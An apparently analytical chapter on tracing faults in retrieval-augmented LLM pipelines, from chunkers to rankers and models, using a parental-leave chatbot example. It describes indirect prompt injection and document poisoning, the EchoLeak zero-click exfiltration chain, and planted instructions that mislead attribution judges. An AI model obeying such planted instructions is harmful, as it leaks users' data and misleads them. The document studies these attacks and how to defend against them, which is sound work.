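Language models rarely guarantee anything with certainty, so Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose guarantees that hold with a stated probability. If *q*ᵢ is the probability that guarantee *i* fails, then

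P(all guarantees hold) ≥ 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ)

If six guarantees each fail 2% of the time, all six hold at least 88% of the time, whether or not their failures are correlated. But this applies only if the failure rates are those of the components inside the assembled pipeline. Llama-3-8B's failure rate on harmful questions, for example, was 0.3% in tests without documents and 9.2% with them. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such probabilities as an open problem, particularly when conditions change after deployment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls adapting these contracts to language models an open challenge.

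#### Missing guarantees in real software

Gaps between assumptions and guarantees are common in published software. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source AI agents call a language model. The programs had checks before and after the call in 82% of these places, but only 5.3% of the places met every requirement the researchers considered necessary. The study excluded retrieval systems that only produce text, so the percentages may not apply to a leave chatbot.

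One of the agents, a research tool called STORM, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or begin its reply with "No". The program rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", with a capital N. If the model refuses to discuss the topic, the program treats the refusal as approval. The programmer assumed that the model would always use the requested form, but nothing in the program ensured it.

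### Defences that interfere with each other

Adding a defence can break an assumption that held before. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences for AI agents that store memories of earlier conversations. An attacker might plant a false memory among them. The first defence blocks phrases typical of attacks, and the second blocks text that did not come from the user. The third uses a language model to check whether each new message looks suspicious. The fourth, a reranker, retrieves ten memories for each question and uses a language model to decide which to trust.

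Each defence was a layer of code around the memory store. When Bhowmik stacked all four, each layer wrapped the next one instead of the store. The reranker's code was written to access the store directly, so it failed on every question. Before the runs that the paper reports, Bhowmik changed the code to pass through the other layers to reach the store.

The bug was easy to find because it caused a crash. Bhowmik warns that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. If the code had skipped the reranker and used the memories unfiltered, the defence would have appeared never to discard anything useful. A defence in an earlier version of the software did fail silently, treating a message or memory as safe if its call to the language model kept failing.

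Defences can also affect each other when the code works. The check for suspicious messages blocked only three of the 750 messages in each run, but each block changed which memories the agent extracted afterwards. In one conversation, only 31% of the agent's answers matched the undefended agent's answers word for word. Average accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit, because accuracy in a single conversation could shift by up to 9 points even when a defence blocked nothing. The study used only ordinary conversations, so it does not show whether the stacked defences protected the agent better or worse against attacks.

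A similar conflict could occur in the leave chatbot. Suppose the employer already uses the weekly-hours rule to block leave answers that ignore the hours in the question. The employer then adds a privacy filter that removes personal details, including "I work 15 hours a week", before the question reaches the rest of the pipeline. Both components work as specified, but the rule no longer finds any hours in the question, so the employee gets the 16-week answer that the rule used to block.

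In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) describe the general problem as the loss of security information between controls. They propose listing, in each component's contract, the information it must pass on unchanged, and requiring evidence for any change. For the handbook, the list might include the section heading "Parental leave", which would have given the ranker the subject of the 8-week exception.

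### The objection that the specifications were incomplete

Someone might object that these cases involve ordinary faults and badly written specifications, because each specification omits an obvious requirement. The model should refuse harmful questions whatever documents it receives, each chunk should identify its subject, and the reranker should work behind other defences. If the specifications included these requirements, Llama-3-8B, the chunker and the reranker would all be at fault.

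Weng and colleagues provide some support for this view. They inferred the requirements of each model call from a description of its purpose, without using the code, so they could find missing requirements before a failure occurred. They then triggered problems in running software through 38 of the resulting weaknesses. In all 38 cases, a small change that enforced the missing requirement stopped the problem.

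But some requirements concern a combination of components. In the date example, both formats are acceptable, but no requirement says that the chunker and the ranker must use the same one. Similarly, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents can together reach a forbidden outcome that neither can reach alone, if the outcome requires two abilities and each agent has a different one. The paper concludes that better component design cannot fix the problem. A rule about which components may work together could prevent it, but someone with authority over the whole pipeline would have to make the rule.

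Other requirements depend on how people use the pipeline. An and colleagues counted unauthorised legal advice as unsafe, but noted that answering legal questions might be acceptable if the documents were statutes. A model's supplier cannot write that exception without knowing which documents the pipeline will use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety is a property only of a whole system in its setting, including the people and organisations around it.

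If the specifications were complete, every failure would involve a fault, but they would have to cover the connections between components and the pipeline's use. When a requirement is missing, responsibility depends on who should have written it. In the leave case, that is probably the employer, which had the handbook, knew that employees would ask about their own hours, and chose how to connect the parts. If the employer adds the requirement after the failure, that does not mean the chunker vendor broke a promise when it made its original delivery.

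A supplier may be responsible for a gap in its testing that the deployer could not see. If a supplier advertises that its model gives unsafe answers to only 0.3% of harmful questions, but doesn't say that it measured this rate without retrieved documents, a deployer could reasonably assume that the rate also applies when the model uses retrieval. The supplier should state the test conditions. Once it has, the deployer is responsible for testing the model with its own documents.

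## Planted documents and the checks that should stop them

A planted document is put into the searchable collection to change the pipeline's answers or actions. None of the documents in the earlier examples were planted, though some were out of date. A planted document may contain a false claim, such as that part-time staff get 26 weeks of parental leave. It may instead contain instructions to the model, such as to ignore the question and reply with something else. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instructions reach the model through a document rather than from the user.

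A few planted documents can be enough to change a pipeline's answers. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added five per targeted question to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The pipeline then gave the attacker's chosen response to between 69% and 100% of the targeted questions, depending on the type of attack and the question set.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

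A word processor can display the words "delete this file" without deleting anything because it handles commands and text separately. A language model, however, receives the system prompt, the question and the retrieved chunks as one sequence of tokens. According to an article in ACM Queue, current models have no strict boundary between instructions to follow and text to use only as information.

Training provides a partial substitute. A model first learns to continue all kinds of text, without treating instructions differently. Developers then train it to follow appropriate instructions and refuse others, but this depends on the model generalising from its training examples to documents it has never seen, and its output is partly random. Marking retrieved text as data, or telling the model in the system prompt not to obey it, therefore makes the model less likely to obey but doesn't guarantee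 that it won't. Strict handling of sensitive data, which ACM Queue describes as the most reliable protection, can keep a file from the model entirely, so that the model cannot leak it whatever instructions it follows.

The same confusion can happen without an attacker. In one of the article's examples, a company gives a model its internal price list and a customer's email so that it can offer a discount. The model might treat the price list as something to pass on and send the customer all of it.

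### The information available to each check

The information that could expose a planted document differs from one point in the pipeline to the next.

| Point in the pipeline | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion, before chunking | Who supplied the document, when, and its full text | Future questions, and the passages that will appear beside it |
| Retriever | The question, and the user's right to read each document | Whether a permitted document is honest |
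| Ranker | The question beside each passage, and any conflict between passages | Which of two conflicting passages is true |
| System prompt | Rules for treating retrieved text, written in advance | The text that will arrive |
| Model | The prompt, the question and the passages together | Reliable evidence of who wrote each sentence |
| Post-processor | The draft answer, and any action it would trigger | Whether the passages behind the answer are genuine |

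Rejecting a planted document at ingestion protects the answers to all later questions. A check there can refuse documents from unknown sources, but this helps only if the approved sources are well guarded. If fifty people can edit the personnel folder, approving the folder means trusting all fifty. A check of the content may catch an obvious instruction to the model, but a planted leave rule of "26 weeks" looks like any other. A check that reads documents one at a time can also miss two documents that do harm only together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested such pairs against GPT-4o-mini, and the pairs produced the wrong answer in 65% to 75% of cases.

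The retriever can apply a permission filter, which removes chunks that the person asking has no right to read, so that an employee's question about leave does not bring up a colleague's medical certificate. The filter does not check whether a document is true, so it passes any planted document that the employee may read, including any email sent to the employee. For stopping planted documents, who can add documents matters more than who can read them, and almost anyone who knows an email address can add to its inbox.

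The way a pipeline applies permissions can also cause failures. If the retriever picks its ten best chunks before applying the permission filter, and the user may read only four of them, the ranker receives four chunks even if the collection holds many other permitted ones. If the pipeline searches with its own broad access instead of the user's, it may follow hidden instructions to retrieve files that the user cannot open.

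The ranker may make the problem worse, because it ranks relevant documents highly and whoever writes a planted document will try to make it relevant to its target question. A ranker could flag that the 26-week page contradicts the handbook, but only if someone has set it up to check for contradictions.

A citation check after the model does little to catch false facts, because the answer "26 weeks" agrees with the planted passage. A check on actions is more promising. If the draft answer would open a link to an unfamiliar address, the post-processor can block it without knowing that a document contained hidden instructions. This check also uses different evidence from a document filter, so the two are less likely to miss the same case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes a related distinction between access control, which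 covers the data a system may read, and action control, which covers what it may do when it acts.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on an organisation's emails and documents. In 2025 the company Aim Security discovered a vulnerability in it, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it in its subtitle as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production language-model system. A zero-click exploit requires no action from the victim.

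According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), EchoLeak combined an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, the model's tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a way for the service to send external requests. In the researchers' controlled demonstration, Copilot retrieved data from outside the email and included it in a request that the attacker could observe.

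Each of the four falls under a different kind of protection.

| Part of EchoLeak | Protection meant to cover it | Why it might let the case through |
|---|---|---|
| The email | A filter on incoming mail | Email from strangers is normal |
| Access to other content | Permissions | The user may be entitled to read both the email and the files |
| Obeying retrieved text | Training, the system prompt or a filter for hidden instructions | None of them separates instructions from data reliably |
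| The outgoing request | Limits on links and other outside connections | Ordinary answers also contain links and images |

The permissions row is the least intuitive. A filter based on the user's own rights would allow Copilot to read both the email and the user's files. The harm came from combining the two and then sending the result elsewhere.

Microsoft repaired the hosted service and reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. Such scores measure how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. Neither the scores nor the repair shows which protection should have stopped the leak. Closing the outgoing path would have stopped it without making the model any less likely to follow instructions in an email. Better training would have made the model follow them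 less often, but any email that still succeeded could have leaked data through the open path.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier vulnerability in the same Microsoft product, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. Like EchoLeak, it began with an email, but the user had to click a link before any data left. The user was therefore a last check, though a weak one, because the link contained data that the user could not see. EchoLeak required no click, which removed even that check. Amazon fixed a comparable flaw in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. That fix works whether or not the model obeys a hidden instruction, but it makes the product less convenient.

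The location of a check matters as well as its type. ShadowLeak, another flaw from 2025, affected OpenAI's Deep Research tool when users connected it to their Gmail accounts. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's service, not the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a company monitoring its own computers might therefore have found no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, after a report in June, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

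### Tracing an answer to its passages

After a failure, an investigator can try to find the document behind it. The most obvious method is to remove one passage at a time, rerun the model and measure the change. If *O* is the wrong answer and *i* is a passage, then

removal score of *i* = P(*O* | all passages) − P(*O* | all passages except *i*)

Scoring passages by removing them one at a time fails when either of two passages is enough to produce the wrong answer. If two planted pages both contain the 26-week figure, removing one leaves the other, so both score close to zero. Giving the model one passage at a time solves that problem but misses cases where two passages produce the wrong answer only in combination.

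Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle both situations. Imagine adding the passages to an empty context one by one, in a random order, and recording how much each raises the probability of the wrong answer. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φ(*i*) = average of [P(*O* | passages before *i*, plus *i*) − P(*O* | passages before *i*)]

Suppose two passages are responsible and the model gives the wrong answer either always or never. Each passage then gets the following scores.

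| Situation | Passage alone | Removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both passages are necessary | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Testing every order takes a lot of computation because the number of orders grows rapidly with the number of passages. In practice, investigators sample a few orders and accept some error.

TracLLM reduces the computation by searching groups of passages. To find the five passages most likely to be responsible among 50, it divides them into eight groups of six or seven, scores each group and keeps the five with the highest scores. It halves those groups, scores the halves, and continues until each remaining group contains a single passage. Wang and colleagues also average only the highest fifth of a passage's contributions, since a passage that completes a chain of reasoning contributes nothing when it is added before the rest of the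 chain. Assuming exact Shapley values, they prove that the search finds every responsible passage if any one of them is enough to produce the output, or if all are necessary, provided that the investigator asks for at least as many passages as are responsible.

They tested the methods on a small Llama model that received 50 passages per question, with five planted documents in the collection for each.

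| Method | Planted passages found | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 24% | 32.5 |
| Asking the model which passages it used | 74% | 0.9 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 82% | 152.2 |
| Testing each passage alone | 87% | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 144.2 |

Testing each passage on its own was almost as accurate as TracLLM and about 80 times faster, so it would be a sensible place to start. But when the wrong answer required two planted passages, it found only 36% of them, compared with 91% for TracLLM. Asking the model takes little computation but is easy to subvert. GPT-4o identified 88% of the planted passages, but only 50% when those passages contained an instruction not to cite them.

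More than two minutes per answer is acceptable for an investigation but too slow for checking every answer before the user sees it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, reports that a newer method, AttnTrace, reduces this time by using the model's attention signals.

### Searching the collection for suspects

Removing the passages that reached the model may not end the attack, because other planted documents can move up the ranking and take their place. Two tools therefore search the collection itself, starting from a wrong answer that a user reported.

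*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which retrieves the documents closest to the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one led to the wrong answer. It removes the documents that the model flags and retrieves again, repeating this until it has enough documents that the model has not flagged.

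Much the same team later built RAGOrigin, the tool in *Who Taught the Lie?* It sorts the collection by similarity to the question and gives the documents to the model in batches, starting with the closest matches. It stops once only half of the batches have reproduced the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen suspects. Each suspect *u* then receives three scores:

- *S*(*u*), the similarity between the document and the question;
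- *Q*(*u*), how well a small language model can predict the question from the document;
- *W*(*u*), how likely that model is to give the wrong answer from this document alone.

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale and averages them:

responsibility(*u*) = (*S*(*u*) + *Q*(*u*) + *W*(*u*)) / 3

Finally, it sorts the suspects into two clusters and labels the higher-scoring cluster as planted.

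On two sets of questions and nine types of attack, RAGOrigin classified 97% to 100% of suspect documents correctly. Each case took about two seconds on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees. Under one attack, RAGForensics missed 79% of the planted documents on one set of questions and 87% on the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instructions in the planted documents that misled the model judging them. An investigator who relies on a language model's opinion can thus be misled in the same way as the pipeline. RAGOrigin also needed its wider search, because it missed up to 80% of the planted documents when it considered only the five best matches.

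These figures come from cases in which someone had planted documents. RAGOrigin always forms two clusters, so it will flag at least one document even when none were planted. In the original leave case, the genuine 16-week rule is close to the question and makes the answer "16 weeks" very likely, so it would probably land in the flagged cluster.

Zhang and colleagues propose screening out such cases by asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. The test recognised 97% of ordinary errors on public question sets. It would probably miss the leave error, because a model without the handbook has no basis for answering "16 weeks".

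An attacker could also exploit the tool by reporting correct answers as wrong, so that the company deletes genuine documents. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person review each case. Their method covers only single questions, not longer conversations, in which an earlier message might have contributed to the failure.

#### Finding the sentence

Deleting an entire chunk can remove useful text along with the planted part. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) introduces RAGCharacter to find the specific words responsible for an answer. The pipeline saves the exact prompt behind each answer. When an answer looks suspicious, RAGCharacter hides one chunk at a time and reruns the model, then does the same with sentences and phrases inside the most influential chunk. In the paper's example, a pipeline names Sydney as Australia's capital although one of its chunks correctly names Canberra. The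 search leads to another chunk, then to its sentence "Australia's capital is Sydney", and finally to a few words within that sentence.

RAGCharacter's score measures the overlap between the text it marked and the text an attacker had planted, with 1 as a perfect match. It averaged 0.86 to 0.98 on one set of questions, depending on the attack, and 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder one. On the first set, more than 90% of the text marked by older tools had not been planted, because those tools flag whole passages. To limit computation, RAGCharacter tests at most five chunks, five sentences and twelve phrases in each round.

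It can only trace answers that match a planted claim. On the harder questions, 27% to 48% of the answers from four small open models matched no planted claim, although some of those answers may have been correct.

### Why naming the document does not settle responsibility

Cui and Liu gave several models the same five kinds of planted text. On the easier questions, three of the models had very different results.

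| Model | Declined to answer | Repeated a planted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0–2% | 86–95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34–49% | 48–57% |
| GPT-5-mini | 93–97% | 3–6% |

Tracing Gemma's false answers would lead to the planted text, and deleting that text might well correct them. But replacing the model would usually have prevented the false answers too. As Wang and colleagues note, an output depends on the model as well as the passages.

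Gemma was not necessarily at fault, because a model instructed to answer only from the retrieved passages is following its instructions when it repeats a false but plausible one. GPT-5-mini's caution also had a drawback, since its users rarely got an answer. The comparison doesn't measure how often it declines when nobody has planted anything, so it may decline often in general rather than in response to these texts. Some attackers want the pipeline to refuse, and a model that declines so readily would help them.

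The type of planted content is a better guide to responsibility. A false fact points towards ingestion, where someone could have checked who wrote the document and whether that person had authority over leave rules. The model usually can't check this. Hidden instructions point more towards the later components. If the system prompt tells the model to treat passages as data and the model follows an instruction in one anyway, it has violated the system prompt. A post-processor meant to block unknown addresses is faulty if it opens one.

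Suppose a former contractor put the 26-week page into the personnel folder. Investigators might identify the page in seconds with RAGOrigin, and they might trace it to the contractor through the folder's history. The contractor is to blame for the deception, but several other people could have prevented the failure. The IT department could have closed the contractor's account, the personnel department could have required approval for new documents, and the engineers could have set the ranker to flag conflicts with the handbook. Deciding which of them was responsible requires knowing who had agreed to do what and having records of what each component received.

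Sometimes the document's author has done nothing wrong. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews, which puts generated answers above search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The source was a joke on the discussion site Reddit, and Wang and colleagues used TracLLM to identify it among the retrieved texts. The joke's author had not planted it and had no duty to Google's users. Google's pipeline turned the joke into cooking advice by retrieving it and presenting it as an answer.

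## Finding a cause by changing one component at a time

Removing a retrieved passage and rerunning the model shows whether that passage affected the answer. Engineers can test a whole component similarly by replacing its output with a correct one and checking whether the failure disappears. This test takes more work than reading the record of a failed run, but it shows what would have happened if that component had produced the correct output.

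### The steps of the test

1. Freeze everything that could differ between runs: the question, the documents, the settings and the version of each component. Save what each component produced in the failed run.
2. Decide what counts as a failure.
3. Choose a component, keep its original output, and rerun all the later components several times. These reruns are the control.
4. Replace that output with a correct one and rerun the later components the same number of times.
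5. Compare the two failure rates:

repair effect = share of control reruns that fail − share of replacement reruns that fail

An effect of 1 means the pipeline always failed before the replacement and never afterwards. An effect near 0 means the replacement made little difference, and a negative effect means it made failures more frequent.

A correct output is one that a working component could have produced from the input it received. Replacing the leave chatbot's draft with "8 weeks" would therefore be an unfair test of the model, because the five chunks it received lack the exception.

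### The test on the parental-leave answer

The leave chatbot told an employee who works 15 hours a week that they could take 16 weeks of parental leave, when the correct answer was 8. The chunk containing the exception did not mention parental leave, and the ranker left that chunk out. The table shows invented results for 20 reruns of each version.

| Component replaced | New output | Wrong answers in 20 reruns |
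|---|---|---|
| None (control) | The original outputs | 19 |
| Chunker | The exception chunk now starts with the heading "Parental leave" | 1 |
| Retriever | The original exception chunk moves from ninth place to second | 19 |
| Ranker | The original exception chunk is among the five passed on | 8 |
| System prompt | An added instruction to warn that part-time rules may differ | 2 if a warning is enough, 19 if only "8 weeks" is right |

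The chunker's repair effect is 19/20 − 1/20 = 0.9. With the heading in place, the ranker scores the exception as relevant and the model's input shows what the 8 weeks are for. The retriever's effect is zero because the ranker rescores every chunk regardless of arrival order.

The ranker's effect is 0.55. In these results, the model receives "Staff working under 20 hours a week receive 8 weeks" and usually treats the sentence as being about parental leave. The test leaves the heading off this chunk because adding it would repair the chunker as well as the ranker. The effects of the chunker and the ranker add up to more than 1, so they can't be shares of the blame.

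With 20 reruns per version, the ranker's 0.55 is uncertain by roughly 0.24 in either direction. With five reruns, the uncertainty would be almost 0.5, and the engineer could hardly tell a moderate effect from none. The last row shows why the engineer has to define failure before the reruns. Otherwise, someone who wanted to blame or defend the system prompt could choose the definition that gave the result they preferred.

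### Why the control matters

A pipeline that failed once may succeed the next time without any repair. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often this happens with AI agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. They restored a failed run to the moment before a chosen action, replaced that action and let the agent continue, repeating this five times. They then subtracted the success rate of five reruns with the original action from the success rate with the replacement.

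The agents succeeded in 27.7% of reruns that started at a random point with nothing changed. A useless repair tested with a single such rerun would therefore have appeared to work more than a quarter of the time. The same failures recurred in 96.5% of unchanged reruns that started at the first irreversible action, such as a refund. Because the starting point affects the result, a control is fair only if it starts at the same point as the rerun with the replaced component.

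Some repairs made the agent's results worse. In one case, an AI model suggested refunding a different amount. The agent failed in all five reruns with that change, but succeeded in three of five with the original refund.

A replacement can also change more than the prompt's content. Adding a missing passage makes the prompt longer, and removing irrelevant ones makes it shorter. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (Du, 2026) checked for this with sham edits, which inserted unrelated text of matching length in the same positions. Compared with the sham edits, the repair rate was 22 percentage points higher for adding the right evidence and 10 points higher for removing irrelevant passages, so changes in length and position could not explain all the repairs.

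### Repairs that work only together

Du applied both kinds of edit to the same failed answers, keeping the question, the order of the passages, the model and its settings fixed. In 600 of the failures, the retrieved passages lacked some of the evidence needed to answer the question.

| Edit | Failures repaired, out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Add the missing evidence | 197 |
| Remove irrelevant passages | 53 |
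| Both | 285 |

The last figure follows from the paper's other counts. It includes 89 answers that neither edit could repair alone. In one case, the question was where the creator of *Call for Help* works, and the correct answer was TWiT.tv. The model's first answer was LockerGnome. The answer stayed the same when Du only added the missing evidence, and changed to TechTV, which was also wrong, when Du only removed the irrelevant passages. The model produced the correct answer only when Du made both edits.

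An engineer who tried the edits one at a time would have found that neither helped and might have looked elsewhere for the cause. In another 27 cases, at least one edit worked alone but the two failed when combined.

Testing combinations solves this problem, but the number of reruns grows quickly. Six components have 15 pairs and 64 possible combinations of original and replaced outputs. At 20 reruns each, testing every combination would take 1,280 runs for a single question. It makes more sense to test single components first, and then pairs if no single replacement helps.

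### Unrealistic substitutes

Du calls these edits "oracle-like" because the missing evidence came from the benchmark's own annotations. An engineer testing the leave chatbot has the same advantage, since they know that the answer is 8 weeks and therefore which chunk the ranker should have kept. A large repair effect shows that leaving out the chunk mattered, but not that any ranker on the market would have kept it.

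An alternative is to use the real output of another ranker, but then the result applies only to that ranker. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compared a pipeline with ranking switched on and off, using the same 500 questions, and found little difference. Its ranker scored chunks by embedding similarity, much as the retriever had already done, so it added little new information. The finding doesn't extend to rankers that read the question and chunk together, which do matter.

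### Results that depend on the other components

A repair that works with one model may fail with another. Du repeated the test with four small models. Adding the missing evidence repaired 33% of the relevant failures with Qwen3-4B but only 10% with Mistral-7B. All four models failed to name Venice as the birthplace of an Italian Baroque composer. Either edit alone corrected the answer for three of them, while Mistral needed the missing evidence. A label such as "retriever fault" may therefore stop indicating the right repair when the supplier updates the model.

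In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) found that the ranker's effect varied too. They tested 12 combinations of retriever, ranker and model on 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the government. The table shows how the share of correct answers changed when they replaced a general ranker with one trained on legal questions.

| Retriever | With GPT-4o | With EXAONE-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
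| Embeddings | +1.3 points | −0.3 points |
| Keywords | −0.5 points | −2.1 points |
| Both | +0.5 points | +2.3 points |

With EXAONE-3.5, whether the legal ranker appears to help or hurt depends on the retriever. The differences are small, with each percentage point representing about ten questions, and the scoring was inconsistent. GPT-4o judged each answer twice, and in 43% to 61% of cases its verdicts were inconclusive because they changed with the order in which it read the answers. Kim and Lee also modelled how retrieval and ranking scores related to correct answers, but they describe these relationships as associations, not causal effects.

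Whether later steps are rerun after a change matters most in pipelines that search several times and use each result to choose the next search. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, changed a fact in the results of one search, let the pipeline continue, and then tried to identify that search by repairing one search at a time. One version of the test kept the later searches as recorded, and the other reran them after each repair.

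When the first search was the altered one, the two versions identified it in 88% and 92% of failed runs. When the second was altered, the version that kept the later searches identified it in 59% of 51 failures, and the version that reran them did so in only 14%. This is probably because both versions started with the first search and stopped as soon as a repair worked. The document collection was still correct, so when the pipeline restarted from the first search, the second search could find the true fact, and the first search was wrongly identified as the cause.

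Keeping the later searches has a different weakness, because they may already depend on the false fact. Correcting the fact's source may then not help, while correcting a later search that contains the answer may. A control that reran the searches without any repair would help separate real repairs from lucky second attempts. Pothuru and colleagues list that control as future work.

### Putting faults in deliberately

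Fault injection reverses the replacement test. It starts with a run that works, replaces a good output with a bad one and follows the consequences. Naveed and colleagues used it to build part of RAGLog Faults, a dataset of 3,134 labelled runs for training and testing a tool that looks for faults in logs.

The fault injector sits between the pipeline and the outside services that the pipeline calls, and alters one call during a run. It might misspell a name before the embedding model receives the question, delete the relevant chunks from the retriever's results, or move them below the ranker's cut-off. Later components then react as they would to a real fault. All the questions came from earlier runs in which the same pipeline had shown no fault.

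The researchers injected a change into one stage of each of 634 runs. Language models acting as judges, which were not told whether or where a change had been made, found a fault at the targeted stage in 345 runs. In the other 289, the change caused no fault there. For example, the ranker might demote one relevant chunk but pass on another containing the same fact.

For the final test set, the researchers chose 480 of these runs, 30 for each combination of pipeline and stage, and gave priority to runs with confirmed faults. This raised their share from 54% to 67%, so the rates below are not natural absorption rates. The embedder in the table is part of the retriever in the six-component division.

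| Stage | Injected runs | Confirmed faults | Wrong answers among confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question rewriter | 60 | 60 | 17 |
| Embedder | 150 | 150 | 19 |
| Retriever | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Ranker | 60 | 29 | 26 |
| Generator | 150 | 33 | 17 |

Confirmed retriever and ranker faults almost always led to wrong answers, while embedder faults rarely did. Misspelling the main name in the question produced wrong answers in 3 of 74 runs, and cutting the question in half did so in 16 of 76.

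The definitions explain only part of this contrast. The judges called the embedder faulty whenever the text it received distorted the question, whether or not this affected the search. They called the retriever faulty only if none of its chunks contained information needed for the answer. A harmless disturbance could therefore count as a fault in the embedder but not in the retriever. But a gap remains when every injected run is counted, confirmed or not. At least 49 of 60 retriever injections ended in a wrong answer, compared with 19 of 150 embedder injections.

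Of the 322 confirmed faults, 194 left the answer correct. In these hidden faults, unlike in absorbed injections, the component actually failed.

### Presence and cause in ordinary runs

Naveed and colleagues labelled 1,500 runs without injecting faults. Of these, 551 had a faulty stage, and 202 of those 551 still ended in a correct answer. Of the 357 wrong answers, 252 (71%) came from runs with a fault somewhere before the generator.

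The paper's introduction says only that such runs "have" an earlier fault. A later passage makes the stronger claim that a stage before the generator "caused" the 252 wrong answers. Supporting that claim would require correcting the earlier fault in each run and checking whether the answer became right.

Some faults in the runs with wrong answers may have been as harmless as those in the 202 runs with correct answers. Suppose the question rewriter drops a date, the retriever finds the right chunk anyway, and the generator misreads it. Restoring the date would not correct the answer, even though the run has a fault before the generator. The published counts imply that the generator was also faulty in at least 30 of the 252 runs. Either fault, or the two together, might have caused the wrong answers in those runs.

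Faults before the generator may still have caused most of the 252 wrong answers. These faults were most common in the retriever, followed by the ranker, and confirmed faults in those two stages nearly always led to wrong answers in the injection experiment. If the labels are correct, faults in those stages could have caused at most 252 wrong answers.

Given Du's results, the true number could be well below that maximum. Evidence was missing in all 600 failures in the table above, but supplying it corrected only a third of them. The missing evidence may have contributed to the other failures, but it was not the only obstacle. Du's questions required several facts and the model was small, so the proportion could be quite different in the pipelines that Naveed and colleagues tested.

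The labels are also open to doubt. Two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged each stage with access to the correct answer, and Claude Opus 5.5 settled their disagreements, which arose in 367 of the 1,500 runs. That access may have made the judges more likely to find a fault when an answer was wrong.

No person checked the test labels. The researchers reviewed 64 development runs in which the answer was correct but the judges had faulted the generator only for unsupported statements. They overturned 19 of those labels, often because the statement was common knowledge or a harmless elaboration. Similar mistakes in the test set would make hidden faults look more common than they are.

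The judges also had no label for the chunker. In the leave case, they would have blamed the ranker under their rules, because the retriever found the exception and the ranker left it out. The replacement test could show that a heading added by the chunker would have prevented the failure, but only if someone thought to try adding one.

Predicting the test's result from the failed run alone would avoid having to run the test. Du trained classifiers to do this using the question, the passages and the wrong answer. The classifiers could predict somewhat whether a particular edit would work. But they predicted the full pattern of results correctly for only 63.7% of failures, compared with 64.6% for always guessing that no edit would help.

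## Finding the faulty component from logs

Replacement tests require repeated reruns and someone who can supply a correct output for each component. That is practical for one serious failure but not for thousands of questions a week. Reading the log, which records what each component received and passed on, takes less work. Software can sort many failures this way, but the results only estimate what a rerun would show.

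### Working backwards from a known answer

Leung and colleagues used software called RAGEC to label the 832 wrong answers in their tests. RAGEC must be given the correct answer to every question, so it suits a prepared test set better than a live chatbot.

RAGEC first works out which chunks the correct answer depends on. It gives a small language model, GPT-4o mini, the question, the correct answer and every chunk of the source document, and asks which chunks are necessary. It repeats the request ten times and keeps the chunks that the model chose at least nine times. It then applies these rules in order, starting at the end of the pipeline:

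1. If more than half of the necessary chunks reached the model, label the error "generator" (system prompt and model together). Use the same label if there are no necessary chunks, since the question probably has no answer in the documents and the model should have declined.
2. Otherwise, if the retriever returned a necessary chunk and the ranker dropped it, label the error "ranker".
3. Otherwise, list the concepts in the question. If the necessary chunks contain fewer than 80% of them, label the error "chunker".
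4. Label everything else "retriever".

RAGEC does not require all of the necessary chunks for a generator label because two chunks may contain the same fact.

In the leave case, the necessary chunks are the 16-week rule and the 8-week exception. Only the rule reached the model. Since that is exactly half of the necessary chunks, the error does not count against the generator. The ranker dropped the exception, so RAGEC would label the error "ranker" and never examine the chunker. But the exception chunk does not mention parental leave, so GPT-4o mini might not identify it as necessary. The 16-week rule would then be the only chunk counted as necessary, and RAGEC would label the same answer a generator error.

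Leung and colleagues compared RAGEC's labels with their own for 377 wrong answers.

| Component | Labelled by people | Labelled by RAGEC | Same label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunker | 77 | 83 | 49 |
| Retriever | 161 | 127 | 85 |
| Ranker | 46 | 45 | 22 |
| Generator | 93 | 122 | 62 |

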